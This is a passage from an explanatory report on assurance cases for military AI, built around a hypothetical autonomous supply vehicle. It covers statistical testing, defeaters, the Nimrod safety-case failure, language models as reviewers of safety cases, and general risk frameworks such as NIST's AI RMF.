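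Dividing the domain into combinations of conditions exposes such gaps. Three light levels, three kinds of weather, four road types, four postures and three kinds of clothing give 432 combinations, a coarser division than the 1,440 counted earlier. Spreading 2,995 encounters evenly gives each combination about seven. Seven detections in seven encounters support only the claim that the miss rate is below 35%. To show a miss rate below 1 in 1,000 for each combination separately, the team would need about 1.3 million encounters, or some 50 years of testing at 100 a day.

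Civil aviation faces the same problem. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (Keane, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) describes an assurance case for a simulator of British airspace and follows draft guidance from the European aviation regulator. The guidance suggests dividing the data into boxes by relevant features and checking that the samples fill them sufficiently. A team can use this method to find where it has no data, but a box with some data may still have too little to support a rate.

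An army cannot test all 432 combinations to the same depth, so it has to decide which ones matter most. It could put most of its test encounters into the dark, wet and crouching combinations, and claim that the network does at least as well in the others. The safety case should present that claim as an engineering assumption. It may be wrong, since low sun on a dry road can blind a camera that works well in rain.

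### An enemy who chooses the conditions

Random sampling works when chance decides who steps into the road, but an enemy chooses to do so. If 1 in 100,000 people on the base wore a clothing pattern that always defeats the network, a test of 2,995 encounters would have about a 3% chance of including any of them. A test with no failures is therefore almost no evidence about how the network would handle an intruder who wears the pattern deliberately.

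Running more test encounters can't establish a failure rate against an enemy, because there is no fixed population of enemy tactics to sample. Butler and Finelli note that testing becomes harder still if the probability of failure changes over time, though their example covers only a system whose condition changes during a mission. An opponent who looks for weaknesses raises that probability. A reliability claim should therefore state its conditions, such as "at most 1 failure in 1,000 encounters on this base, when nobody is trying to deceive the vehicle". The results of attack tests have to support a separate claim that gives no failure rate.

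### Bringing in earlier evidence

The formula leaves out what the team learned about the vehicle before its first encounter, which is usually a good deal. Bayesian statistics can use that knowledge. The reviewer states a prior, a distribution of belief over possible miss rates, and updates it with the test results. But few reviewers can justify a complete distribution, and when the test produces no failures, the answer depends heavily on the shape they choose. Zhao, Salako and colleagues warn that convenient choices risk "dangerously unsound reasoning".

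Their alternative, conservative Bayesian inference, requires much less from the reviewer. A reviewer might be willing to state only that there is a 75% chance that the vehicle misses no more than 1 person in 10,000. Infinitely many distributions fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least confidence after the test. That distribution puts the 75% at exactly 1 in 10,000, the highest miss rate that the statement covers, and the other 25% just above the limit of 1 in 1,000, where a bad vehicle is hardest to tell from a good one.

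For the supply vehicle, the method cuts the 2,995 clean encounters to about 2,050. A reviewer who starts at 90% needs about 830. One who starts at 50% needs about 3,270, more than the simple formula requires, because this reviewer wants a 95% probability that the vehicle meets the limit, not just a test that bad vehicles rarely pass. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako, 2025) extends the approach to worst-case values for the probability that software will run without failing in future, which is often what its user wants to know.

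The saving is justified only if the 75% is. Zhao, Salako and colleagues would base that figure on sources such as simulations, verification of the safety subsystems, and the record of similar systems, by asking what fraction of systems that passed similar checks proved sound after long use. Few armies have a long record of using uncrewed vehicles with neural networks. A reviewer who picks 75% because it feels reasonable is cutting about 950 encounters from the testing based on a guess, though other reviewers can at least see the number and dispute it.

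### Comparing the vehicle with a driver

The army could instead argue, as British policy may allow, that the vehicle is no worse than the soldiers who now drive the supply runs. It would then not have to justify 1 in 1,000 as a tolerable rate, but this approach seldom reduces the testing needed. In the United States, road accidents killed about 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven in 2013. By the formula, autonomous cars would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. Waymo, the American robotaxi company, had driven just over 20 million miles on public roads by 2020, according to Zhao, Salako and colleagues.

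Suppose that on the base the army's own drivers miss 1 person in 1,000 and the vehicle misses 1 in 2,000. By a standard calculation, a team would need around 37,000 encounters for the drivers and another 37,000 for the vehicle to have an 80% chance of showing that the vehicle is better. Each is twelve times the number needed for claim 2, because the team must estimate two unknown rates and the difference between them is small.

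A small comparison can also mislead by finding no difference. Keane and colleagues want AI air traffic controllers to keep aircraft the required distance apart at all times, but for other measures they would use hypothesis testing to look for parity with experienced human controllers. If a test finds no significant difference, the AI may be as good as the humans, or the test may have been too short to show that it is worse. The team can avoid this by declaring in advance how much worse would be acceptable and showing that the difference is smaller than that margin.

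The people who get hurt may also differ even if the average is equal. Drivers often fail to notice people when tired or distracted, while a network may consistently fail to detect people of one kind. The new vehicle could be more dangerous for soldiers in camouflage even if it made the base safer overall.

### Counting encounters in daily use

Shadow running, with soldiers still driving, would collect encounters faster than staged tests. Ten vehicles meeting 20 people a day would reach 2,995 in 15 days of normal work, with the right mix of conditions. But the records must be detailed. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes what a useful log contains. Each entry covers one decision rather than one camera frame, and includes the software version, the driving conditions and what the software decided.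 Someone then works out the correct decision by a rule fixed beforehand and independent of the software's output.

Logs often leave out the kind of error. In an invented example from Salako and Muhammad, a system makes 50,000 decisions with two false alarms and two misses. If the log recorded only "four errors", a reviewer could not tell how many were misses. At 95% confidence, four misses would support a claim that the miss rate is at most about 1 in 5,500, while no misses would support a claim of at most about 1 in 16,700. Salako and Muhammad found that data without this detail can lead to dangerously optimistic claims even when an assessor tries to use it cautiously, so the remedy is to record the kind of each error.

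The correct answer is sometimes hard to establish. If the vehicle lets the driver carry on and nothing happens, no braking was needed, but if it brakes and nothing happens, nobody knows whether a collision would have followed otherwise. Salako and Muhammad note that analysts can simulate the missing outcome, but that the result depends on the model they use. Claim 2 is easier to check because the team only needs to know whether a person was in the path, which camera footage can usually show.

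### Simulated encounters

A simulator can stage 1.3 million encounters without putting anyone in front of a vehicle. These encounters are evidence about the real vehicle only to the extent that the simulator resembles the real base, so a safety case that relies on them must argue that the two are similar enough.

The airspace case that Keane and colleagues describe is a detailed public attempt at such an argument. It concerns a digital twin, a virtual copy of a real system that engineers keep supplied with data from it. Britain's air traffic service NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter built the twin to train and test AI air traffic controllers. Its top claim is that the twin has "sufficient fidelity and accuracy for its intended uses". The argument beneath has four strands:

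- the recorded data, from more than 20 million flights since 2016, is accurate and complete enough
- the twin can replay past traffic so that it matches those records
- the part that predicts where aircraft will fly matches the replays
- AI controllers can connect to the twin and receive correct information, and assessors can measure how they perform

Each strand uses the previous one as its standard of truth, so the team can tell where an error came from. For example, the twin treats an instruction to fly "at no less than" a given speed as an instruction to fly at exactly that speed. If an aircraft speeds up in reality but not in the simulation, the predictor could look wrong even though the fault is in the twin.

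To test the predictor, the team generated descents by Boeing 737-800s and compared them with real descents kept out of training. Since real pilots and loads vary, it compared whole distributions instead of single flights. One measure was the largest gap between the two cumulative curves, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. For the time taken to descend, the gap was 0.158, so at some point in the descent the share of simulated aircraft that had levelled off differed from the real share by about 16 percentage points.

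It is unclear whether 0.158 is good enough, because Keane and colleagues set no fixed pass mark for these distances. They start by asking whether the distributions look alike and whether the model improves on its earlier versions. This part of the evidence does not meet the condition that producers fix in advance which results would count against a claim. Other parts are stricter. The model's average prediction has to beat the industry's standard prediction, and its 95% ranges should contain the real value 95% of the time. The team says it does not yet claim to have assured the twin, and that it is arguing for accuracy and fidelity, not safety. The work covers military aircraft only where they affect civil traffic.

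An army could build the same chain for the supply vehicle by replaying real encounters in its simulator and comparing the network's responses. Comparing misses would achieve little. If the network missed nobody in 500 real encounters or in their simulated copies, the army could conclude only that the real miss rate is probably below 0.6%, six times the 1 in 1,000 limit in claim 2. Running millions of encounters in a simulator checked this way could not establish that the network meets that limit.

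The team would learn more by comparing real and simulated values of something that varies from one encounter to the next, as the airspace team did with descents. The distance at which the network first reports a person is a good choice, since the vehicle needs that report before the 15-metre mark. Five hundred real distances can show whether the simulated ones are too long, too short or too uniform. Estimating how often the distance drops below 15 metres still requires extrapolating from common encounters to rare ones, and the safety case should list this as an assumption. The simulator can then run all 432 combinations, and the team can stage real encounters in those where the simulated network reports people latest. If the real network reports people much later than the simulated one on wet nights, the team should distrust every simulated wet night until it has found out why.

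## How is an assurance case challenged?

Errors in an assurance case come to light only if somebody looks for them. The safety case for the Nimrod, a British reconnaissance aircraft, went through several years of work and a formal sign-off without anyone seriously trying to find fault with it.

### A safety case that failed

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had most probably overflowed during in-flight refuelling and ignited on a hot-air duct in a bay with no fire suppression. Designers had created the danger in three steps, fitting the duct in about 1969, a second hot-air system in about 1979 and permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989.

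*The Nimrod Review* (2009), an independent inquiry led by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss of RAF Nimrod XV230. Haddon-Cave calls the aircraft's actual safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in the review's executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, carried out the first two phases of the safety case, and a Ministry of Defence project team carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

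BAE's engineers left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Hazard H73, the risk of fire around the hot duct, was marked both "Open" and "Unclassified". According to the review, BAE gave its customer the misleading impression at handover meetings in 2004 that the work was complete. The project team then rated H73 "Tolerable", and QinetiQ signed off BAE's work without having read any of its reports.

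The documents existed and seem to have been at least partly auditable. The review criticises both the project team and QinetiQ for failing to read the reports properly, which suggests a careful reader could have found the gaps.

Many of those involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Even a perfect record would, on its own, have implied only about an even chance of another 30 years without a failure. The record was not perfect either, since Nimrods had leaked fuel in the 1970s and 1980s, and a hot-air duct had ruptured on another Nimrod in 2004.

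In a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled that BAE took four years over the Nimrod safety case and charged several hundred thousand pounds. Nobody at the aircraft's home base had any part in writing it, and very few people there knew it existed. One of the dozen faults he found in military safety cases generally was that auditors tended to examine the process and not the substance. A former inspector told Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove train crash that railway auditors also followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

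The review recommended that the ministry keep safety cases but write them in-house, give front-line crews and maintainers a major role, and rename them "Risk Cases" so that nobody would start by assuming safety. The government accepted almost all of its 84 recommendations, according to Haddon-Cave's 2013 speech (Judiciary of England and Wales, *"Piper 25" Oil & Gas UK Conference*). The new name did not last, and the Military Aviation Authority still writes that safety cases are "all too often" stores of evidence with nothing linking that evidence to the claim.

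### Looking for confirmation

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes and to read unclear results in its favour. Writing a safety case seems to encourage it, because an engineer who has to show that a vehicle is safe has a reason to collect successful tests and to stop once there are enough of them.

Nancy Leveson, a professor at MIT who studies accidents in complex systems, argued in a 2011 paper on safety cases in regulation that engineers should try to show that a system is unsafe, because the value of safety engineering lies in finding hazards and flaws. Her testimony to a US Senate committee that year, the MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry*, describes a "Paperwork Culture" in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe but spend little time making it so. She cites the Nimrod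 aircraft as an example.

Haddon-Cave agrees with much of her diagnosis. He calls many safety cases self-fulfilling prophecies and warns that a diagram with "the system is safe" at the top encourages its authors to work backwards from that conclusion. But he calls safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly, and he blamed the way the Nimrod safety case was made, not the method.

The Nimrod case also shows that a team needs a record of what happened to each doubt raised, as well as people who look for ways the system may be unsafe. BAE's engineers had listed the fire hazard that probably killed the crew, but it stayed open and unclassified until somebody rated it tolerable without a sound basis.

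A diagram can hide complications in the record behind it. Haddon-Cave repeats an example from Tim Kelly in which a safety case claims that "all identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated" and cites a hazard log where the situation is far less simple. In *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, Hawkins (2025) accepts that confirmation bias is a weakness of current practice. He expects a better process to reduce it more than new notations or tools would, and proposes one that focuses on risk and on how the system may be unsafe.

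### Searching for defeaters

A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, the evidence for it, or the inference from that evidence to the claim. It often starts with "unless". For example, a defeater for the claim "the vehicle stops for people in its path" is "unless ice on the road lengthens its stopping distance".

John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein, of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, developed eliminative argumentation, a method based on defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim or its evidence. It draws on Francis Bacon's idea that one learns more by ruling out alternatives than by collecting favourable examples. A team writes down a claim, lists the reasons it might be false, and looks for evidence that would eliminate each one. The team then asks what could be wrong with that evidence, which produces further defeaters, and continues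 until the remaining doubts are negligible or somebody openly accepts them.

Under this method, confidence grows only when the team eliminates a doubt. Another 500 encounters on dry afternoons add little if nobody doubted the vehicle's performance then, but 50 on wet nights could remove a serious doubt. If the team has eliminated eight of ten defeaters, it writes "8|10". This count does not mean the claim is 80% likely to be true, because the two remaining defeaters may be the most serious.

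Robin Bloomfield, who helped write the Adelard templates, and John Rushby, a computer scientist at the American research institute SRI, made defeaters part of a broader approach in their 2020 manifesto, *Assurance 2.0*. They want each step of an argument to be one of a few standard types, with a side claim as in the Adelard templates, so that any remaining doubt is visible. They consider a case finished when the team has searched thoroughly for defeaters, dealt with them, and believes that no credible new information would change the decision.

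Assurance 2.0 also guards against confirmation bias by having reviewers ask how likely a result would be if the claim were true and if it were false. Suppose the supply vehicle completes 200 encounters without a miss. A good vehicle that misses 1 person in 10,000 would do this 98% of the time, but a bad one that misses 1 in 500, twice the limit in claim 2, would still do it 67% of the time, so the clean run hardly helps the reviewer tell them apart. With 2,995 encounters the figures are 74% and 0.25%, so a clean run of that length would be strong evidence against the bad vehicle.

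The templates that Bloomfield's team wrote for Dstl also include general ones for defeaters and for confidence in evidence. A reviewer can apply these to any part of a case, which helps them decide where to start looking.

Recording what the reviewer finds is a separate problem. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, reviewed 46 papers and drew from them 16 criteria for documenting a defeater. They turned the criteria into a one-page form. Its writer answers six questions:

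- What does the defeater affect, and who or what found it?
- Why does it matter, and what does it assume?
- Who assessed it, and with what expertise?
- When does it arise?
- Where in the system, and in what conditions, does it apply?
- How can the team reduce or monitor it, and what risk remains?

The form also has a version number and a status, such as open, mitigated or residual. If each of BAE's hazards had had a form like this, anyone could have counted the open ones in a few minutes, provided that people recorded the statuses honestly.

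Gohar and colleagues describe a drone that combines radar, cameras and radio signals to avoid other aircraft. The safety case assumed that the sensors would back one another up. The defeater on their card is that badly calibrated sensors can make the same mistakes, so that combining them makes matters worse. The proposed remedy is to stop the camera pointing too near the sun. This would not fix radar clutter, which the card also lists as a cause, so the remedy is incomplete even though the card is fully filled in. The flight figures on the card are best treated as illustrative.

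They also warn of "defeater hacking", in which a team lists many minor doubts, answers them all and leaves out the serious ones. The count of eliminated defeaters would then look excellent. A team can make this harder by collecting doubts from incident records, system logs and the system's users, and by asking outsiders to add to the list, but no procedure can show that the list is complete. Gohar and colleagues have not yet tested the cards with users. They also report that many published defeaters, amounting to little more than "Unless it doesn't work", are too vague to help.

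### Three defeaters for the supply vehicle

Suppose the team has completed a new test of 2,995 encounters without a miss, enough to support claim 2 at 95% confidence. A reviewer can still doubt the evidence, the step from the evidence to the claim, or the claim itself. Researchers call these doubts undermining, undercutting and rebutting defeaters, respectively.

The evidence is sound unless the scoring overlooked misses. A roadside observer wrote "detected" whenever the vehicle stopped, but the emergency radar may sometimes have stopped it after the network missed the person. The team therefore has to compare the network's own output with the roadside footage. A sample is not enough, because finding no hidden misses in 300 encounters, for example, would rule out only a hidden miss rate above about 1%, ten times the limit. Two people who have not seen the original scores have to check all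 2,995 encounters, which takes each of them about 25 hours at 30 seconds per encounter. If they find no misses, the team has eliminated the defeater. Even one miss means the vehicle has failed the test, because the team registered a rule that allowed none.

The results apply to daily service unless people behave differently outside a test. The volunteers knew the vehicle was coming and entered the road at marked places. Shadow running partly addresses this because the vehicle meets people going about their normal work. But they may step out closer to an empty vehicle than to one with a driver, leaving the network fewer frames in which to detect them, and nobody will know until it drives empty. The team can limit the vehicle to 18 km/h for the first few months, count how often people step out within 10 metres, and reopen the question if the number rises. The remaining doubt stays on record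 as a residual risk that the risk owner has to accept.

The third defeater comes from the driver who has followed the vehicle for months and says it brakes late in the rain. The reviewer writes that the vehicle is acceptably safe at night unless the network misses people who crouch in wet weather. The team stages 60 such encounters and the network misses six people, so the defeater stands. Such encounters are rare enough that claim 2 may still be true, but claim 1 is much harder to defend to a soldier who repairs vehicles outdoors on wet nights.

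More encounters on dry roads cannot resolve this doubt. The team can retrain the network and test it on new encounters on wet nights, or the army can ban the vehicle from driving after dark in the rain and change the context of claim 1 to match. The ban is cheaper and easier to check, but soldiers would have to drive the supply runs on those nights. The card should also name the driver's remark as the source of the doubt, so that a later reviewer knows to talk to the driver before anyone lifts the ban.

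### How much confidence is enough?

Some researchers want to express confidence in a case as a single number. They give each claim at the bottom a probability of being true and combine these into a probability for the claim at the top. Suppose claim 1 depends on ten supporting claims all being true, and each is 95% likely to be true independently of the others. The probability that all ten are true is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. To raise that to 95%, the team would need each supporting claim to be about 99.5% likely.

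If an assurance case needs ten claims to be true, and each is independently 95% likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true is about 60%. A long chain of fairly good arguments can therefore be weak. But the 60% depends heavily on independence. The chance rises to 95% if the claims are always true or false together, and falls to 50% if no two are ever false at the same time. Few teams know enough to say where their own case lies between these limits.

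The result also depends on how a team divides up the argument. A team that groups the same ten points into two broad claims, and gives each 95%, gets about 90%. The vaguer case looks better even though the vehicle is the same. An approval rule with a minimum score would therefore reward teams for leaving out detail.

In 2017, NASA researchers Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway examined proposed methods for quantifying confidence in assurance cases. Proponents had seldom tested their methods through controlled experiments or historical studies, and usually offered an example in which the answer looked plausible. Graydon and Holloway showed that the methods could give implausible answers in other cases, and concluded that they needed more validation before being used to decide whether to field a critical system. Gohar and colleagues, citing this work, warn that people can also manipulate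 the numbers to create an illusion of rigour.

A reviewer can instead judge whether each step is adequate and write down the reasons. Bloomfield and Rushby do this first and use probabilities only once the argument is sound. Another reviewer can dispute a specific reason, such as "the test included no wet nights", more easily than a confidence of 0.83.

Verbal judgements are also weak, because "high confidence" can mean almost anything, and it is hard to see how a risk owner could weigh ten verdicts of "adequate" without some sense of how doubts add up. Numbers seem justified where data support them, as with the miss rate and its 95% confidence level. They are much harder to justify for a claim such as "the list of hazards is complete", where a probability would only be the author's opinion expressed as a number.

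### Language models as authors and reviewers

One safety case for an air traffic control system ran to over 500 pages and referred to nearly 400 other documents. Language models could help with cases this long, and researchers have used them to draft arguments, fill in standard patterns and suggest defeaters. In 2025 Graydon and another NASA researcher, Lehman, reviewed the proposed uses and found that more research was needed to tell whether the models were good enough for them.

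Language models are probably better used to review assurance cases than to write them. A person can dismiss a nonsensical defeater in a few minutes, but a plausible supporting claim with no evidence behind it may go unnoticed into the finished case. A model asked to write the supply vehicle's case could easily write "the network detects people in all weather" and cite a trial that nobody ran. A model can also produce fifty useless defeaters in a minute, so reviewers would need to limit how many they read to keep reading carefully.

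Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Judges*, tested four models as reviewers: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The models reviewed four published cases, including those for an infusion pump and for part of a driving system from the Chinese company Baidu. They judged each one on four criteria:

- whether a reader can follow the argument from claim to evidence
- whether the structure obeys the rules of the notation
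- whether the wording is complete and clear
- whether the argument survives criticism, including defeaters

Yu and colleagues used three kinds of prompt: a plain request, step-by-step instructions, and the same instructions with a worked example. They ran every combination five times, which produced 960 reviews. A researcher scored each review from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) for how informative, coherent and useful it was. DeepSeek-R1 with the instructions and the example had the best average score, 1.95. GPT-4.1 scored 2.19 with the same prompt. GPT-4o with a plain request had the worst score, 3.59.

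The average does not show a difference that matters more for safety. On the criterion about criticism and defeaters, DeepSeek-R1's best prompt scored a nearly perfect 1.1 for informativeness but 3.0 for usefulness, meaning that the reviews explained their points very well but the points were only moderately helpful. The models were generally most useful for checking structure, much of which a conventional program could do.

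All four models also made things up. In the infusion pump case, two different claims had the same label, and Gemini reported that both lacked support when only one did. The models also sometimes missed claims that had no support, which is worrying because the fatal hazard on the Nimrod was an open item in a long list. When a case referred to documents the models had not seen, they tended to report a problem with the documents. A model that reads only the argument can't tell a missing test from one described in a separate report.

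The models' verdicts on the cases were also unreliable. Their average marks all fell in the middle of the scale, so they appeared to agree. On individual reviews, however, they agreed about as often as chance would predict. Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and around 0 for chance agreement, ranged from −0.16 to 0.15. An army therefore could not have relied on one model's verdict to decide whether a case was good enough.

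The study is limited because one person scored all 960 reviews, after agreeing guidelines with a colleague, and had no set of correct reviews to compare them with. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones are far more capable, so the scores no longer show what models can do. The gap between how well models explain and how useful they are may also have narrowed, but this needs testing on cases with known flaws. A ministry that uses a model should record which model it was and what it had access to. Gohar and colleagues include a field for automated tools on their cards for this purpose.

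### Do assurance cases make systems safer?

Nobody has shown convincingly that safety cases work. Leveson complained in 2011 that most writing on them consisted of opinions or advice on how to prepare them, with little data on whether they worked. Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill surveyed the literature for NASA and interviewed practitioners. Their 2017 report listed seven claimed benefits, with evidence for and against each, but they found no controlled comparison that could settle the question.

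The loss of the Nimrod is the best-documented military example, and supporters and critics of safety cases can both cite it. It shows that an organisation can have a safety case, an independent adviser and formal sign-off, and still lose an aircraft to a hazard it had already identified. Haddon-Cave judged afterwards that a better case would have saved the crew. This is plausible because the hazard was known, but it cannot be tested.

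Accident statistics are unlikely to help much in measuring the effect of safety cases, because serious accidents are rare and governments usually introduce safety cases together with other reforms. After Piper Alpha, for instance, safety cases were only one of Lord Cullen's many recommendations, so even a clear fall in offshore deaths would not show how much safety cases had contributed.

*Safety Cases*, a paper by researchers at the University of York, proposes three steps for finding out whether safety cases work. Researchers would first establish what people need from safety assurance, then work out how writing a safety case is supposed to meet those needs, and only then measure whether it does and at what cost. The middle step matters because a safety case could work in several ways. It might help designers notice hazards or help a regulator find weak evidence, and we would learn little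 about one from an experiment on the other.

An army could test fairly cheaply how a structured argument affects reviewers. It could give 40 reviewers the same test reports and hazard records for an invented vehicle, with ten flaws planted in them, and give half of the reviewers a structured argument linking the records to a claim as well. It could then compare how many flaws each half found, how long they took, and how sure they were that they had found them all. One flaw should be a hazard like H73, which the engineers have left open in the log but the argument counts as closed.

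## What do general risk frameworks leave out?

An army that doesn't want to write an assurance case for every AI system can instead manage the risks with a general framework. These frameworks apply to almost any organisation and any kind of AI, so the same one can cover the supply vehicle, a chatbot that answers personnel questions and the software that schedules surgery in a military hospital. The four that matter most to a military buyer are the AI risk framework from the American standards institute NIST, the international standards ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 42001, and the US Department of Defense's tenets for responsible AI.

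An organisation that follows any of the four will produce records, often a great many, so the objection that these frameworks have no mechanism for evidence is wrong as it stands. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) makes the milder criticism that many existing ways of evaluating AI are too abstract to put into practice and lack concrete standards to judge a system by. A more useful test is whether a framework requires a claim about one particular system, an argument linking the results to that claim, and a standard for how much evidence is enough.

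### The supply vehicle under the NIST framework

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) divides AI risk management into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage), which it breaks down into 72 recommended outcomes. The framework is voluntary. Organisations may adopt all or some of the outcomes, and NIST says they are not a checklist.

The govern function is about the organisation. The army would write a policy on AI risk, keep an inventory of its AI systems, record who is responsible for what, train its staff, and plan for failures in AI it buys from others. Most of these records would exist even if the army had never bought the vehicle.

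Under the map function, the vehicle's team writes down its purpose, its users, the roads it will drive on and the assumptions behind it. The team also records what the network is known to handle badly, how people will oversee it, and how likely and how serious each possible harm is. The army sets its risk tolerance, which NIST defines as the readiness to bear risk to achieve an objective. This might be one missed person in 1,000 encounters. NIST expects the map function to give an organisation enough knowledge to decide initially whether to go ahead.

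The measure function covers testing. The team chooses its metrics, starting with the most significant risks, and records any risk that it will not or cannot measure. It documents its test sets and tools, and tests in conditions similar to those in which the system will be used. People who did not build the system, or independent assessors, help with regular assessments. NIST also calls for the system to be "demonstrated to be safe", with the remaining risk inside the organisation's tolerance, and to be able to fail safely when it operates beyond its limits.

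In the manage function, somebody decides whether to proceed. The team then reduces, transfers, avoids or accepts the main risks and documents the risk that remains. It also makes sure someone can switch the vehicle off, and monitors the vehicle in service.

Suppose the vehicle will drive by day and by night, but the team staged all 2,000 test encounters in daylight. The network missed one person. The team files the report and a senior officer approves the vehicle. An auditor who compares the file with the framework finds a tolerance of 1 in 1,000, a measured rate of 1 in 2,000 and a decision to proceed, so everything seems to be in order, even though the team did no tests at night.

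### Revisions and profiles

NIST is revising the framework. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Removing the last of these would affect the govern function most, since one of its six categories covers workforce diversity. None of the three topics concerns how to show that a system is safe, so these deletions alone would not change what an auditor of the vehicle receives. In August 2026 the online copy of NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) still carried a notice that the new version was in progress.

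NIST also publishes profiles, which apply the framework to a particular technology or setting. Its web page, *AI Risk Management Framework*, lists a July 2024 profile for generative AI and an April 2026 concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure, such as power and water. The consultancy KPMG describes a preliminary draft of a cybersecurity profile that covers securing AI systems, using AI for cyber defence, and thwarting attackers who use AI.

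A profile would help the vehicle's team by making the framework more specific. But NIST defines a profile as a way to carry out the framework's existing functions, so writing one does not by itself require anyone to argue that the results support a claim.

### ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 42001

ISO 31000 is a general guide to managing risk of any kind, from currency losses to floods. An organisation sets its scope and criteria, identifies and analyses its risks, decides which ones need treatment, treats them, and keeps monitoring and recording. The result is usually a risk register, in which a military vehicle might take up a few lines. ISO 31000 contains guidelines rather than requirements, so ISO does not intend it for certification.

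NIST quotes a definition of risk management as "coordinated activities to direct and control an organization with regard to risk". These activities control the organisation, whereas an assurance case is about whether a claim is true of a particular system.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and procedures through which it governs its AI. An outside body can certify that the organisation meets these requirements. The organisation must assess the risks of its AI and the effects on people, keep records of the results, audit itself and have its managers review the findings. An annex lists controls, which include documenting how the organisation verifies its AI systems and where their data came from. The organisation states which controls it applies and justifies leaving out the others.

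ISO/IEC 42001 has a stronger mechanism for producing evidence than the NIST framework because an outside auditor samples the records and can refuse certification. The certificate applies to the management system, though. If the supplier of the vehicle's network holds one, the army has some evidence that the supplier has a procedure for testing networks and follows it. The certificate could support a claim about how carefully the supplier controls its data, but it would be irrelevant to claim 2, that the vehicle misses at most 1 person in 1,000 encounters.

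### The Pentagon's tenets and toolkit

In 2020 the US Department of Defense adopted five ethical principles for AI, which was to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. A memorandum of May 2021 from Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary, added six tenets for putting the principles into practice:

- governance of responsible AI across the department
- the trust of the troops who use it
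- a consistent approach throughout a product's development and purchase
- responsible AI in the formal requirements for new systems
- cooperation with allies, universities and industry
- a trained workforce

These tenets mostly describe what the department should build up, such as committees, training and guidance. The tenet on trust comes closest to addressing evidence about a system, because it calls for a testing and evaluation framework that includes real-time monitoring and user feedback.

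The older principles are more useful to an auditor. Under the reliable principle, each AI capability should have a well-defined use, and the department should test and assure it within that use. Under the traceable principle, methods, data sources and documentation should be auditable. Together they cover the context and auditable evidence in an assurance case, but they don't require the argument that connects the evidence to a claim.

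In November 2023 the department's digital and AI office released a voluntary toolkit for project teams. In its SHIELD assessment, a team lists "statements of concern", which are ways the project might violate the principles, and turns them into things it can check. The team then tries to fix the problems, evaluates the results, logs the work and keeps monitoring. For the vehicle, one concern might be that the network overlooks people in dark clothing. These statements resemble defeaters, and a project that took them seriously would already have partly challenged its own safety case. But a list of concerns with answers is closer to the hazard log that American rules already require than to an argument that the vehicle is safe.

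### Claim, argument, threshold

NIST's outcome on safety is nearly a claim, because it is about one system that an organisation is about to deploy and it could turn out to be false. But organisations may choose not to adopt it, and it does not explicitly call for documentation, unlike ten of the 13 outcomes NIST lists for evaluating AI systems, including those on privacy and environmental impact. A team that adopts the whole framework would still record its safety tests, because another outcome covers test sets and metrics. However, nobody would have to write a single statement of what the vehicle is safe for, and under which conditions, that a reviewer could show to be false.

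None of the four frameworks requires the kind of argument found in an assurance case. NIST's framework includes several things a good argument needs. It recommends that teams consider whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure, document how far the results apply beyond the conditions of development, and evaluate whether their testing methods work. A conscientious team that followed this advice would notice that daylight tests are weak evidence of how a network performs at night. But a team could skip these steps and produce much the same file. It can decide to proceed because it believes the network performs as well in the dark, without having to write that belief down.

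Adler and Klaes found a similar gap in the tables of prescribed measures for safety electronics, but the committees that wrote those tables had a kind of product in mind. NIST wrote its framework for every sector and use, so it cannot rest on an unwritten argument that a complete set of records makes a particular vehicle safe. An auditor who infers that the vehicle is safe because the records are complete commits what Solozobov calls the container fallacy.

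Risk frameworks and assurance cases differ least on the third point, how much is enough. NIST does not prescribe a risk tolerance because it considers acceptable risk highly dependent on context. It concedes that where nobody can settle the tolerance, a risk management framework may not yet be readily applicable. It does recommend stopping development or deployment when a risk is unacceptable, for instance when severe harm is already occurring, which for the vehicle would probably mean after it had hit someone. Assurance cases have no built-in threshold either, so whichever method the army uses, somebody has to choose the 1 in 1,000 figure. The international standard for assurance cases sets no requirements on the quality of their contents, and Britain's JSP 936 leaves the adequacy of evidence to risk owners.

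The army also needs a second threshold, for how sure it must be that the vehicle stays under the first. If the vehicle misses once in 2,000 encounters, the test supports, at 95% confidence, only a miss rate of about 1 in 420 or lower, which is not enough to show that it meets a tolerance of 1 in 1,000. A team that follows NIST's advice to report uncertainty alongside test results would find this out. Someone writing an assurance case could still overlook it, but the case has the advantage that the writer must give a reason why the test is enough to support claim 2, so a reviewer can do the calculation and object.

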